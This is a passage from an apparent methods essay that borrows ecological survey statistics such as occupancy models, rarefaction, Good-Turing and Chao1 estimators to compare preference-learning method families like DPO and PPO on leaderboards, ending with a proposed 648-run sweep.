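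The standard model does not allow for false detections, so a single pass counts as proof that a family is capable. But measurement noise can let an incapable family pass, and this error becomes more likely with more attempts. If an incapable family has a 3% chance of a false pass on each attempt, its chance of at least one is 9% after three attempts and 46% after twenty. Contamination is harder to catch because a contaminated base model may pass every time, which would look like strong evidence of capability.

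Finally, people have to record their failures. The model still works well when some visits don't take place. In MacKenzie and colleagues' simulations, losing a fifth of the visits at random increased the standard error by only 11%. But a developer who withholds a bad score has made the visit and hidden the result. If three failures are on record and the true number is fifteen, the family's chance of being able to pass is 3%, not 34%. Hidden failures make people too hopeful about a family, while copying and differences in skill tend to make them give up on it too soon, and an analyst can't assume that these errors cancel.

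### Families with few good configurations

A pond with a hundred frogs is easier to survey than a pond with two. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating abundance from repeated presence–absence data or point counts*, built this into the model. If $N$ animals live at a site and a visit detects each of them independently with probability $r$, the chance of detecting at least one is

$$p = 1-(1-r)^N$$

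They assumed that $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of things scattered at random. If its mean is $\lambda$, the probability that a site has at least one animal is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. The model can therefore estimate both occupancy and abundance from records that show only whether observers found the species on each visit.

For method families, $N$ could be the number of good configurations at a site, and $r$ the chance that one attempt finds a particular one of them. With $r$ at 5% and a prior of 0.5, the formula gives:

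| Good configurations, if the family is capable | Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that the family can pass after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 37% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% |

Ten failures are nearly conclusive evidence against a family that would have ten good configurations if it worked, but much weaker evidence against a family that would have only one. PPO may be closer to the second case, since Xu and colleagues found that it needed three design choices.

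The analogy isn't exact. One visit can detect several birds, but one attempt tests a single configuration, so the chance of passing is $N \times r$. The difference is small when good configurations are rare. With four of them, the chance is 20% instead of 19%, but with ten it is 50% instead of 40%.

Royle and Nichols tried their model on five bird species at 50 roadside stops in New Hampshire, where one observer had made 11 counts at each stop. For all five species, it fitted better than a model with constant detection. It estimated occupancy for the hermit thrush at 49%, compared with 42% from the constant-detection model. In simulations with varying abundance, the constant-detection model consistently underestimated occupancy because it treats some sites with only a few animals as empty. On a leaderboard, the same error would lead an analyst to conclude that families with few good configurations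 have none.

The abundance estimates depended heavily on the assumed distribution. A Poisson distribution gave an average of 2.2 wood thrushes per stop. A negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation between stops, gave about 30, which Royle and Nichols rejected as impossible because they knew roughly how many thrushes fit in a wood. We don't have a similar sense of how many good configurations a method family has, so an equally absurd estimate might go unnoticed.

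### Passes that should not count

Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, developed models that allow for false detections. The models divide detections into certain ones, such as a frog in the hand, and uncertain ones, such as a faint call that an observer could have misheard. Only uncertain detections can come from an empty site. The certain detections therefore identify some sites as definitely occupied, and data from those sites help estimate the pattern of true detections.

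An earlier model did not use detections known to be correct. It often gave unrealistic estimates because it could not separate two reasons why detection rates vary between sites. Some sites may have many false detections, while at others the species may be hard to find.

Miller and colleagues tested their new models on recorded frog calls, in an experiment where they knew which sites were occupied. The standard model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. The new models were highly accurate once a small share of the true detections counted as certain.

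Miller and colleagues then analysed real surveys of three frog species at 124 sites in Maryland. The estimated chance of a false detection per visit was 3.0% for bullfrogs, 2.7% for pickerel frogs and 0.8% for green frogs. Allowing for these small rates cut the estimated occupancy of pickerel frogs by more than half. However, a standard measure of model fit only slightly favoured the adjustment for pickerel frogs, and slightly favoured leaving it out for bullfrogs, so the data could barely show whether it was necessary. They suggest averaging the results of the models with and without the adjustment when there is doubt.

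On a leaderboard, an ordinary pass would be an uncertain detection. A pass could count as certain if the model also passed on new questions that could not have been in its training data, by a margin too large for noise to explain. Until somebody runs that test, the chance that a family with $k$ passes in $n$ attempts is really capable is

$$\frac{\psi\,p_{11}^{\,k}(1-p_{11})^{n-k}}{\psi\,p_{11}^{\,k}(1-p_{11})^{n-k} + (1-\psi)\,p_{10}^{\,k}(1-p_{10})^{n-k}}$$

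where $p_{11}$ is the chance that an attempt passes if the family is capable and $p_{10}$ is the chance of a false pass if it is not. Suppose these are 20% and 3%, and the prior is 0.5. One pass in three attempts gives an 82% chance that the family is capable. One pass in twenty gives only 15%, because a capable family would usually have passed several times by then. A leaderboard that lists only successes would show both families with one pass each.

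A leaderboard's operators could retest a random sample of passes instead of all of them, just as Miller and colleagues needed hand-caught frogs from only a subset of sites. The sample has to represent the rest, though. If operators retest only the top few models, they may learn little about false passes among lower-ranked models.

### Is the correction worth making?

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, argued that adjusting for missed detections is sometimes no better than ignoring them. They fitted occupancy models to surveys of two Australian birds, the brown thornbill and the yellow-rumped thornbill, in patches of woodland among pine plantations. Observers visited each patch twice per survey. For the yellow-rumped thornbill, which observers seldom detected in later surveys, the occupancy estimates varied widely, from 0% to 100%.

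They then simulated 5,000 surveys in which all the model's assumptions held. About 5% of the fits produced estimated probabilities of practically 0 or 1. When they made the species rare, that share rose to 48%.

Welsh and colleagues' main objection was that differences in abundance can look like differences in occupancy. They simulated a species that occupied the same share of patches everywhere but was easier to detect among older pines, as it would be if it were more abundant there. Detection also varied between patches of the same age, which the fitted model did not allow for. The occupancy model tended to show higher occupancy among older pines, and an analysis that ignored detection had a similar bias. Surveying more patches made the false trend appear more consistently. They concluded that the extra visits and modelling were not worth the trouble in such cases, and that researchers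 could not identify these cases from the data.

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, who included MacKenzie and Wintle, disputed most of this. They pointed out that some of the extreme estimates had to be errors, because 120 of the 5,000 fits under ideal conditions gave an occupancy of zero even though observers had detected the species. They suspected the software, and when they used a different program, none of the fits had this error and 98% had no extreme values.

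They also thought that the abundance simulation was unusually harsh. Among the younger pines, more than a fifth of the occupied patches had a detection probability below 5%, while others had a high one. They repeated the simulation with the same average detection probabilities but less extreme variation. With 55 sites and two visits, adjusting for detection gave almost the same mean squared error (a measure that combines bias and random variation) as not adjusting. With 165 sites, adjusting gave less than half the error of not adjusting.

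Ignoring detection also makes it impossible to tell how wrong the answer is. If a single visit finds a species at 24% of sites, the species may live at 40% of them and be fairly easy to detect, or at 80% and be hard to detect. Repeat visits can distinguish these possibilities with enough data.

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues' own results show that the benefit of adjusting depends on having enough data. In one scenario that met all the assumptions, with 55 sites and two visits, the adjusted estimates had 2.8 times the mean squared error of the unadjusted ones, because adjusting removed the bias but added a lot of random variation. With 165 sites, the adjusted estimates had slightly lower error.

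In their short reply *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) agreed that ecologists should not simply ignore imperfect detection. But they argued that examples where adjusting for it works do not refute an example where it fails, and that a researcher cannot tell from the data which case applies.

For well-designed wildlife surveys, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues seem to have the better argument. Their adjusted estimates did slightly better even in the harsh scenario that Welsh and colleagues had chosen. That argument may not carry over to leaderboards, which are probably closer to the harsh scenario than to a typical survey. A family with one narrow range of good settings may be almost undetectable at some sites, while at others a skilled team with a published recipe would pass nearly every time. Leaderboards also have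 far fewer repeated attempts, and few public ones could supply 55 sites for one family, let alone 165 with several independent attempts at each.

A small invented example shows how unstable the estimates could be. Suppose people try a family at ten sites, with two attempts at each, and get one pass at each of three sites. Since no site has a repeated pass, the model's best estimate is that the family can pass at all ten sites, with a 15% chance per attempt. If one of the failures at those three sites had been a pass, the extra success would have lowered the estimated share of sites where the family can pass to 40%, and raised the estimated chance per attempt at such sites to 50%. Both calculations are correct, but twenty attempts are too few to support either estimate.

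Applying the formula for a run of failures with several assumed detection probabilities would be safer than estimating everything from such sparse data. If a family has failed 20 times, an analyst could report that its chance of being capable is 1% if good configurations are common enough for a fifth of attempts to pass, and 26% if only a twentieth would. That range is wide, but readers can see that it comes from the assumed detection probability.

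### Choosing the pass mark

A toad is either in the pond or not, whereas a family's ability to pass depends on where somebody sets the pass mark. With a low enough mark every family is capable, and with a high enough one none is. Suppose a family that works at a site produces scores with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 4, and a family that doesn't work never comes close to passing. With a prior of 0.5, the meaning of 20 failures changes with the mark:

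| Pass mark | Chance that one attempt passes, if the family works | Chance that the family works after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 16% | 3% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 39% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 49% |

When the mark is high, failure is so common that it provides hardly any evidence. An advocate of the neglected family could set the mark at 64 and say the question is unresolved, while a sceptic could set it at 56 and say it is settled. Analysts should therefore choose the mark before looking at the results, preferably on a practical basis such as the score of the model already in use, and repeat the calculation with other marks.

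The definition of "can pass" also needs a minimum success rate. If scores follow a normal distribution, every family has some chance of passing any mark, so every site counts as occupied. But a family that would pass once in 10,000 attempts is of no use to a practitioner. An analyst could call a family capable only if at least 5% of attempts would pass. With this definition and a prior of 0.5, 58 independent failures are always enough to be 95% sure that a family is not capable. The definition also excludes the nearly undetectable cases that caused problems in the thornbill simulations. Skill would still matter, because the 5% has to refer to attempts by a particular kind of team.

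Reducing scores to passes and failures discards information. Welsh and colleagues made the same complaint about replacing animal counts with presence or absence. With a pass mark of 60, a score of 59.9 and a crashed run both count as failures, but the 59.9 is a much better reason to try again. When the scores of all 20 attempts are available, it is better to estimate the budget curve from them. Occupancy models are more useful when the records show only whether each attempt worked, as a developer's notes on abandoned runs might.

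## Rarefaction and estimates of what has not been tried

When a leaderboard shows every submission's score, an analyst can compare method families at an equal number of submissions even if their totals differ. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species counts from samples of different sizes. A net that brings up 1,000 animals usually holds more species than one that brings up 100 from the same stretch of seabed. In 1968 Howard Sanders, who studied seafloor animals, estimated how many species a large catch would have contained if it had been as small as the catch he was comparing it with. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction.

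### Cutting every sample to the same size

Suppose one catch holds three worms, two clams and a crab, and another holds only a snail and a shrimp. The larger catch has more species, three against two. But in 4 of the 15 possible pairs of animals from the larger catch, both animals are the same species, so a random pair has 1.73 species on average, fewer than the two in the smaller catch.

For a leaderboard, the best score can take the place of the number of species. If a family has $n$ submissions, its expected best score after a random cut to $m$ of them is

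$$\hat V(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{m-1}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score and $\binom{n}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ submissions from $n$. The $i$-th lowest score is the best of the chosen group only if the other $m-1$ all come from the $i-1$ scores below it, which gives the numerator.

In an invented example, one family has six submissions, with scores of 48, 50, 51, 53, 55 and 60, and another has two, with scores of 54 and 58. Among the 15 possible pairs from the larger family, 60 is the better score in five, 55 in four, 53 in three, 51 in two and 50 in one. The average of the 15 winners is 55.4. Repeating this for other sizes gives the family's estimated budget curve:

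| Submissions allowed | Larger family | Smaller family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 57.0 | no estimate |
| 4 | 58.2 | no estimate |
| 6 | 60.0 | no estimate |

The larger family's best score is 2 points higher than the smaller family's, but when both are limited to two submissions, its best score is 2.6 points lower on average. This is weak evidence for the smaller family, because a third of the possible pairs from the larger family include its top score of 60, which beats the smaller family's best of 58.

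The correction also works on families C and D from the earlier example, where C usually ranked first only because it had 50 attempts to D's five. With C cut to five attempts, D leads by 2 points on average and ranks first in about three comparisons out of four. Most of the remaining error comes from D. C's figure is an average over many possible groups of five attempts, but D has only one such group, so its figure is its raw best score, with no averaging to reduce the effect of luck.

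### The same curve from machine learning

Dodge and colleagues reached almost the same calculation while trying to improve how researchers report tuning. They assumed random search, in which each configuration is an independent draw from fixed ranges. They used the share of observed scores at or below some value to estimate the chance that one attempt scores at or below it, then raised that share to the power $m$ to estimate the chance that all $m$ attempts do. This is the same as drawing $m$ scores with replacement, so one score can come up twice, whereas rarefaction draws without replacement.

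Dodge and colleagues also used the curve in reverse, to estimate how much tuning had produced a published score. In their sentiment-classification test, the neural network needed about 16 configurations to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. For one published result with no reported budget, they estimated a budget of about 18 GPU-days. This method could help with leaderboards, which also omit effort. But it assumes that the original team searched at random, and they suspected that the teams they examined had tuned by hand.

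Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that drawing with replacement gives too low an estimate on average for any budget above one attempt, unless the scores hardly vary. Their unbiased alternative is the rarefaction formula. For the example families with six and two submissions, drawing with replacement gives 55.0 and 57.0 at two attempts, while the rarefaction formula gives 55.4 and 58.0.

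One simulation, based on real document-classification results, gave each of two networks 25 attempts. The original estimator on average ranked the worse network first for budgets of 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also checked bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores many times. With 50 recorded attempts, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20.

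Dodge's group replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased estimator varies more from sample to sample. In simulations with 30 attempts, the original estimator had the lowest mean squared error. The group then took 100 real tuning runs for each of two classifiers and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 runs from them. The unbiased estimator picked the worse classifier more often, so the group recommends the original.

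For leaderboards, the unbiased formula still seems better. The reply's test used the same number of attempts for both classifiers, so the bias lowered both estimates. When the numbers are unequal, the bias mostly lowers the smaller family's estimate. At five attempts, drawing with replacement would lower C's expected figure by about 0.1 points and D's by about 1.1, which would remove half of D's real lead. The test also compared the classifiers at the full sample size, where the unbiased estimate is the best observed score, so its poor results there partly reflect a weakness of best observed scores in general.

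### When submissions are not random draws

Rarefaction can't compare families at more attempts than the smaller sample contains. The two scores of 54 and 58 give no estimate for three attempts, so we can't tell whether the larger family would overtake the smaller one there. Dodge and colleagues likewise made no claims about budgets larger than the number of attempts they had run. Rarefaction is therefore of little help to a practitioner who can do ten runs if the neglected family has only two submissions.

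The formula also doesn't account for the order of the submissions. Suppose the larger family's scores arrived in the order listed, as each team improved on the one before. After two submissions its best score was 50, below the 55.4 expected from a random pair. But a newcomer today could start by copying the recipe that scored 60, so 55.4 may be too low an estimate of their best score after two submissions.

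If one team made several related submissions, an analyst could draw whole teams at random instead of single submissions. Ecologists similarly resample entire nets or plots, because animals caught together are often alike. This reduces the problem of near-copies within a team, but not the problem of teams learning from one another.

Selective disclosure can reverse the result. Suppose the smaller family's developers made ten attempts, of which eight scored 50, one scored 54 and one scored 58, and submitted only the top two. The expected best of two random attempts from all ten is 52.3, about 3 points below the larger family's 55.4. Cutting both families to two submissions compares the smaller family's two best attempts with random pairs from the larger one.

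### Counting the ideas nobody has submitted

Ecologists use other estimators for the number of species nobody has seen yet. For a method family, a species could be a distinct design idea. In another invented example, 40 submissions each add one main idea to plain DPO, such as a target margin or an adjustment for length. Of the 12 distinct ideas, four common ones account for 30 of the submissions, two appear twice each, and six appear only once.

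The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next submission will contain a new idea:

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of ideas seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of submissions. Here it is 6/40, or 15%. To see why this works, imagine that any one of the 40 submissions had arrived last. Its idea would have been new only if no other submission used it, which is true of six.

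*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes a theorem showing that a version of the estimator does nearly as well as an ideal one that knows every probability but not which item each belongs to. It does worse than simple frequencies for common items, but that matters little when the question is about unseen ones. However, when *Forking* (2026) used it on training text to predict how often a context would be followed by a continuation that had not appeared there, the estimates closely followed the difference between common and rare contexts but were too low overall.

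The statistician Anne Chao's estimator, Chao1, gives the total number of ideas, seen and unseen:

$$\hat S = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $f_2$ is the number of ideas seen exactly twice. Suppose each rare idea turns up an average of $\lambda$ times, at random. The expected numbers of such ideas seen zero, one and two times are then in the ratio $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives the first, which is the number unseen.

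In the example, Chao1 gives an estimate of about 21 ideas in total, so at least nine are probably missing from the leaderboard. The estimate is a lower bound because some ideas may be so rare that the data provide no evidence of them. The first-order jackknife, a simpler estimator, adds roughly one unseen idea for each idea seen once, for a total of about 18.

These figures depend heavily on how someone classifies the ideas. Suppose a second analyst decides that the two submissions sharing one of the ideas seen twice are really different ideas. There are now eight ideas seen once, one seen twice and 13 in all. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 15% to 20%, but Chao1 jumps from 21 ideas to 44. Preference-learning methods are hard to sort even into families, so disagreements of this size seem likely.

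### Species in software

Computer scientists already use these estimators to decide when to stop testing a program. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. It treats each input as an animal and the input's path through the program's code as the animal's species.

In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million, and Chao1 put the total at around 6,370 paths. After a day, the Chao1 estimate had fallen to about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. Even with tens of millions of inputs, the Chao1 estimate was too high at 12 hours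 and too low at 24.

Böhme then ran the fuzzer on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours per run. For four programs, the estimated total came within 10% of his best figure for the true total after 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths after 100 hours, and an estimated third of all paths were still missing. After 800 hours, it had found an average of about 10,800.

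The main difficulty is that this kind of fuzzer changes its search as it runs. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations, which makes neighbouring paths easier to find. In the JPEG test, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, then rose sharply. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the chance of further discoveries with such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

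Model developers learn from earlier submissions too, so a count of rare ideas on a leaderboard could understate how many will appear next. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* proposes a correction that uses the recorded data to simulate many campaigns in which no learning occurs. A leaderboard with 40 submissions has far too little data for this correction.

Dependence between species can cause the opposite error. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* addresses the dependence between lines of code that run only if others do. Treating the lines as independent leads to considerable overestimates of what is left to find. Design ideas are also introduced together. SimPO, for instance, made three changes to DPO at once. If no other submission had those changes, SimPO alone would add three to the count of ideas seen once.

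It is still unclear when the fuzzing estimates are reliable. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test 12 estimators on generated programs whose reachable code is known. They also plan to group the inputs from 32 real programs into longer and shorter time intervals, since a reliable estimate should not depend on the interval length. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a proposed rule that estimates become trustworthy when the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. In the invented DPO example these numbers are six and two, so the estimate would not yet be trustworthy under this rule.

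Böhme also says the method does not apply to testing tools that work through a program systematically, so that every input takes a new path. Almost every species then appears once, however few remain undiscovered. Research papers have a similar problem, because researchers usually need a new idea to get published. Li's list of 20 DPO variants names each one once. Good-Turing would give a 100% chance that the next variant is new, and Chao1 would put the total at about 200. Neither number means anything, because a list of distinct methods can't contain repeats. An analyst would have to count the methods people used in ordinary submissions, where popular ideas recur.

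### Theorems a language model has not mentioned

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a smoothed Good-Turing estimator to estimate how much language models know but have not shown. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference websites and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many queries. They ran a similar test on diseases.

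Including estimates of unseen items changed some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but 21 of the 36 estimates in their table of theorems and diseases are above 50%.

Extrapolating to 100 times the data is also ambitious, since ecologists usually stop at double the original sample. Böhme cites a proof that the largest range over which any estimator can guarantee accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. For the 600,000 answers in the theorem test, that range is about 12 times as many additional answers, so the theory does not guarantee the estimated totals, though they may be right.

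In the DPO example, the usual limit would allow a forecast for 40 more submissions. The standard formula predicts about four new ideas among them.

### New ideas and better ideas

Good-Turing and Chao1 use only the number of times each idea appears, so they estimate how much is untried but not how good it would be. If the six ideas seen once had scored 45 or 65, the estimates would still be a 15% chance of a new idea and a total of about 21 ideas.

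Böhme draws a limited conclusion about risk from such counts. If testing has found no bug, any remaining bug must lie on an unseen path, so the next input is no more likely to trigger a bug than to reach a new path. Similarly, the chance that the next submission brings a new and better idea can't exceed the chance that it brings any new idea, which is 15% here. This limit doesn't cover improvements from tuning old ideas, and the large differences between DPO settings suggest that those could be substantial.

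An analyst who wants more than an upper limit has to use scores. The six ideas seen once are the nearest evidence about the unseen ones, since both are rare. If one of the six passed a useful threshold, the estimated chance that the next submission has a new idea and passes would be a sixth of 15%, or 2.5%. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 3% to 56%, so the combined chance could be from about 0.5% to 8%, even if the 15% is exactly right. The six may also be a poor guide, because people may have privately tried other rare ideas and submitted only the better ones.

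The estimates cover only ideas that people would eventually submit if they kept working as they do now. In fuzzing, a single correct value at the start of a file can give access to a region of the program that no earlier input had reached. Early in 2023, a count of rare ideas in preference learning would presumably have consisted mostly of variations on reward models and PPO. It might have shown that many ideas were still to come, but not that one of them would make the separate reward model unnecessary.

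## Measured effort and planned comparisons

Most of the corrections so far have to work around records that don't mention effort. Ecologists avoid the problem when observers note how long they searched, because the search time can go into the statistical model as one more variable. A typical model for the chance $p$ that a visit records a species is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{year} + c \times \log(\text{hours searched})$$

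Here $b$ is the trend over time and $c$ is how much extra searching helps. Because the two are estimated separately, a year of longer visits no longer looks like a year with more animals.

Volunteers often don't record how many hours they searched. A common substitute is list length, the number of species a volunteer reported that day, since someone who lists twenty species has probably searched harder than someone who lists one. Analysts can also add terms for observers' habits, such as a separate baseline for each site or the distance to the nearest road.

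### A test with simulated volunteers

Isaac, van Strien and colleagues (2014), in *Statistics for citizen science*, tested 11 methods for estimating trends from volunteers' records. They simulated ten years of visits to 1,000 sites, half of which held the species of interest. Its range never changed, so any trend a method found was a false alarm. They then introduced five complications, one at a time:

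| What changed over the ten years | Methods with many false alarms | Methods that coped |
|---|---|---|
| The number of visits doubled | Counting the sites with a record | Nearly all the others |
| The balance of visits between occupied and empty sites also shifted | Most, including a simple occupancy model | A fuller occupancy model |
| Short lists rose from 60% to 90% of visits | The share of visits that recorded the species | The same share adjusted for list length; the simple occupancy model |
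| The species became easier to detect | Nearly all | Both occupancy models |
| Half of the other species declined | Shares of visits adjusted for list length | Both occupancy models |

Adjusting for list length failed in the last case because lists shrank as other species disappeared, and the adjustment treated this as a drop in effort. The fuller occupancy model, which also included list length and a term for each site, did best overall. But its false alarms rose about eightfold when short lists became more common, while the simple occupancy model was unaffected. Isaac and colleagues suspect that list length was unnecessary there and may have done harm.

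Biases usually caused more false alarms when there were more records, so a larger leaderboard would not fix a badly specified model. Some simple methods also gave about twice the intended number of false alarms even without any complication, because they treated repeat visits to one site as independent. Treating several submissions from one team as independent could cause the same error.

Isaac and colleagues recommend that recording apps capture the start and end time of each survey. This takes volunteers little work and gives analysts a direct measure of effort.

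### Attempts as a variable

Suppose every leaderboard submission came with the number of attempts its team had made before choosing it. An analyst could then fit

$$\text{score}_i = a_f + c_f \log n_i + u_b + d \times \text{date}_i + \text{error}_i$$

where submission $i$ belongs to family $f$ and uses base model $b$, and $n_i$ is the team's number of attempts. The terms $u_b$ and $d$ remove the effects of the base model and of general progress over time.

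The analyst compares families using the coefficients $a_f$ and $c_f$. Since $\log 1 = 0$, differences in $a_f$ are the differences between families at one attempt, and $c_f$ is how quickly a family's best score rises with more attempts. Together they give an approximate budget curve for each family. If the analyst used the same $c$ for every family, the curves would be parallel and could not cross.

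A straight line in $\log n$ is only a rough fit, because each tenfold increase in attempts usually adds less than the one before. If scores are normally distributed, it is better to replace $\log n$ with $e_n$, the number of standard deviations above the mean expected for the best of $n$ draws. The slope $c_f$ then estimates the family's standard deviation. For the invented families A and B, the lines would be $50 + 5e_n$ and $52 + 2e_n$. They cross at $e_n = 0.67$, which is between two and three attempts, where the budget curves also crossed.

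The analyst has to use each team's own count. If the analyst used the family's total, every DPO submission would have the same number, and the regression could not separate the effect of the total from the effect of DPO.

Submission date and method family may also overlap too much to separate their effects, because a method invented in 2024 has no submissions from 2023. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* describes a similar case in southeastern Australia, where sampling bias follows the daily temperature range so closely that researchers can hardly separate the two using chance sightings.

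### When early success causes the effort

Recording attempts does not solve the problem of people working harder on whatever did well at first. In another invented example, a stronger family has a mean score of 54 and a weaker one a mean of 50, both with a standard deviation of 4. Each family has the same number of teams. Every team makes one attempt, and makes nine more only if the first scores above 52. It then submits its best result. At any equal number of attempts fixed in advance, the stronger family leads by 4 points. The leaderboard would show something else:

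| Comparison | Stronger family's teams | Weaker family's teams | Stronger family's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that stopped after one attempt | 31% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Teams that made ten attempts | 69% | 31% | 3.6 |
| All teams, ignoring effort | 100% | 100% | 6.3 |
| All teams, adjusted for $\log n$ | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |

Ignoring effort exaggerates the stronger family's lead, because more of its teams went on to ten attempts. Adjusting for effort makes the lead too small, because the stronger family's teams stopped only if their first attempt went unusually badly. Among the teams that stopped, the regression therefore compares unlucky results from the stronger family with fairly ordinary results from the other.

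If the form also asked for each team's first score, the analyst could compare those scores and recover the 4 points. Alternatively, someone could set the number of attempts before seeing any results.

### Anchoring uneven records with a survey

A planned survey is expensive, so ecologists would like to combine a small one with the many records they already have. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* does this with two equations for each species $k$:

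$$\log \lambda_k(s) = \alpha_k + \beta_k \cdot x(s), \qquad \log b_k(s) = \gamma_k + \delta \cdot z(s)$$

The first gives $\lambda_k$, how common the species is at place $s$, from conditions $x$ such as rainfall. The second gives $b_k$, the chance that somebody records an individual there, from factors $z$ such as distance to a road. Chance sightings depend on the product $\lambda_k b_k$, while the planned survey depends on $\lambda_k$ alone.

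The model assumes $\delta$ is the same for every species. If observers spend five times as long near Sydney as inland, every species should have about five times too many records there. Records of many species can therefore help estimate one shared bias, and the survey helps separate that bias from the species' real preferences.

The researchers tried this on 36 species of eucalypts and their relatives. They had an average of 764 chance records per species and a survey of 32,612 sites, but four species appeared at fewer than 20 sites. To imitate a smaller survey, they kept 1,000 sites for the species they were testing. Averaging the results they list for 23 species gives an AUC of 0.881 from the survey alone, 0.891 after adding the species' own chance records, and 0.905 after pooling all the species. A target-group background, which used no survey data, averaged 0.896.

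The assumption of a shared bias did not hold exactly. *Eucalyptus punctata*, which grows around Sydney, still had too many coastal records after the correction, though pooling improved its predictions. The constant $\gamma_k$ also varied, with observers apparently making more effort to record rare species.

### The leaderboard version

For method families, the planned survey would be a sweep, a set of runs that one team plans and carries out in full. If $m_f(x)$ is what family $f$ scores on base model and dataset $x$, a simple version is

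$$\text{sweep: } m_f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{leaderboard: } m_f(x) + g_f + \delta \cdot z$$

Here $g_f$ is the amount by which extra tuning and selective disclosure inflate the family's leaderboard scores. The term $\delta \cdot z$ covers recorded influences, such as the type of organisation, that affect all families equally.

Suppose the sweep covers a 7-billion-parameter model, but the organisers can't afford to train one with 70 billion. With invented scores, and organisations of the same type throughout:

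| Family | Sweep, 7 billion | Leaderboard, 7 billion | Leaderboard, 70 billion | Corrected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 | 58 | 66 | 58 |
| PPO | 52 | 55 | 64 | 61 |

At 7 billion parameters, the leaderboard inflates DPO's score by 8 points and PPO's by 3. Subtracting the same amounts from the scores at 70 billion turns DPO's 2-point lead over PPO into a 3-point deficit.

This works only if the sweep and the leaderboard use the same questions, judge and definitions of families, and share some base models. The inflation must also be the same at model sizes the sweep did not test. That is doubtful, because companies that train 70-billion-parameter models may do much more private testing than people who submit small ones. Adding even two or three large runs to the sweep would help check this.

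Families outside the sweep are harder to rank. In the eucalypt study, pooling could estimate where an unsurveyed species grows, but not how common it is overall, because its $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma_k$ can't be separated. A ranking compares families by their overall level. If KTO had a leaderboard score of 57 at 7 billion parameters and no runs in the sweep, its true score would be 49 if its inflation matched DPO's and 54 if it matched PPO's. The sweep should therefore include every family to be ranked, even if some get only a few runs.

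### A sweep of 648 runs

One possible sweep covers eight method families, counting close relatives separately: DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO, online DPO, PPO and GRPO. Each family gets 27 configurations in each of three settings, each pairing a base model with a preference dataset, for a total of 8 × 27 × 3 = 648 runs.

The base models shouldn't be too small. When Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same nine DPO configurations on chat tests, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 or more for base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion.

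A computer would draw the configurations at random from each family's search range, with new draws for each setting. Random draws avoid a grid's bias towards methods with few hyperparameters to tune. They also suit the rarefaction formula, so the organisers could publish a budget curve for each family. Shuffling the order of the runs would stop one family from getting all the newest software or the most experienced engineer.

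If scores within a family have a standard deviation of 4 points, one family's average lead over another across the three settings would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The sweep would then have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 1.8 points. Differences between best scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so with 27 configurations, typical results can be compared much more precisely than best ones.

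The best three configurations in each family and setting would then be retrained with four new random seeds each, for another 288 runs. Their original scores shouldn't count towards the final result, because they may have been chosen for a lucky score.

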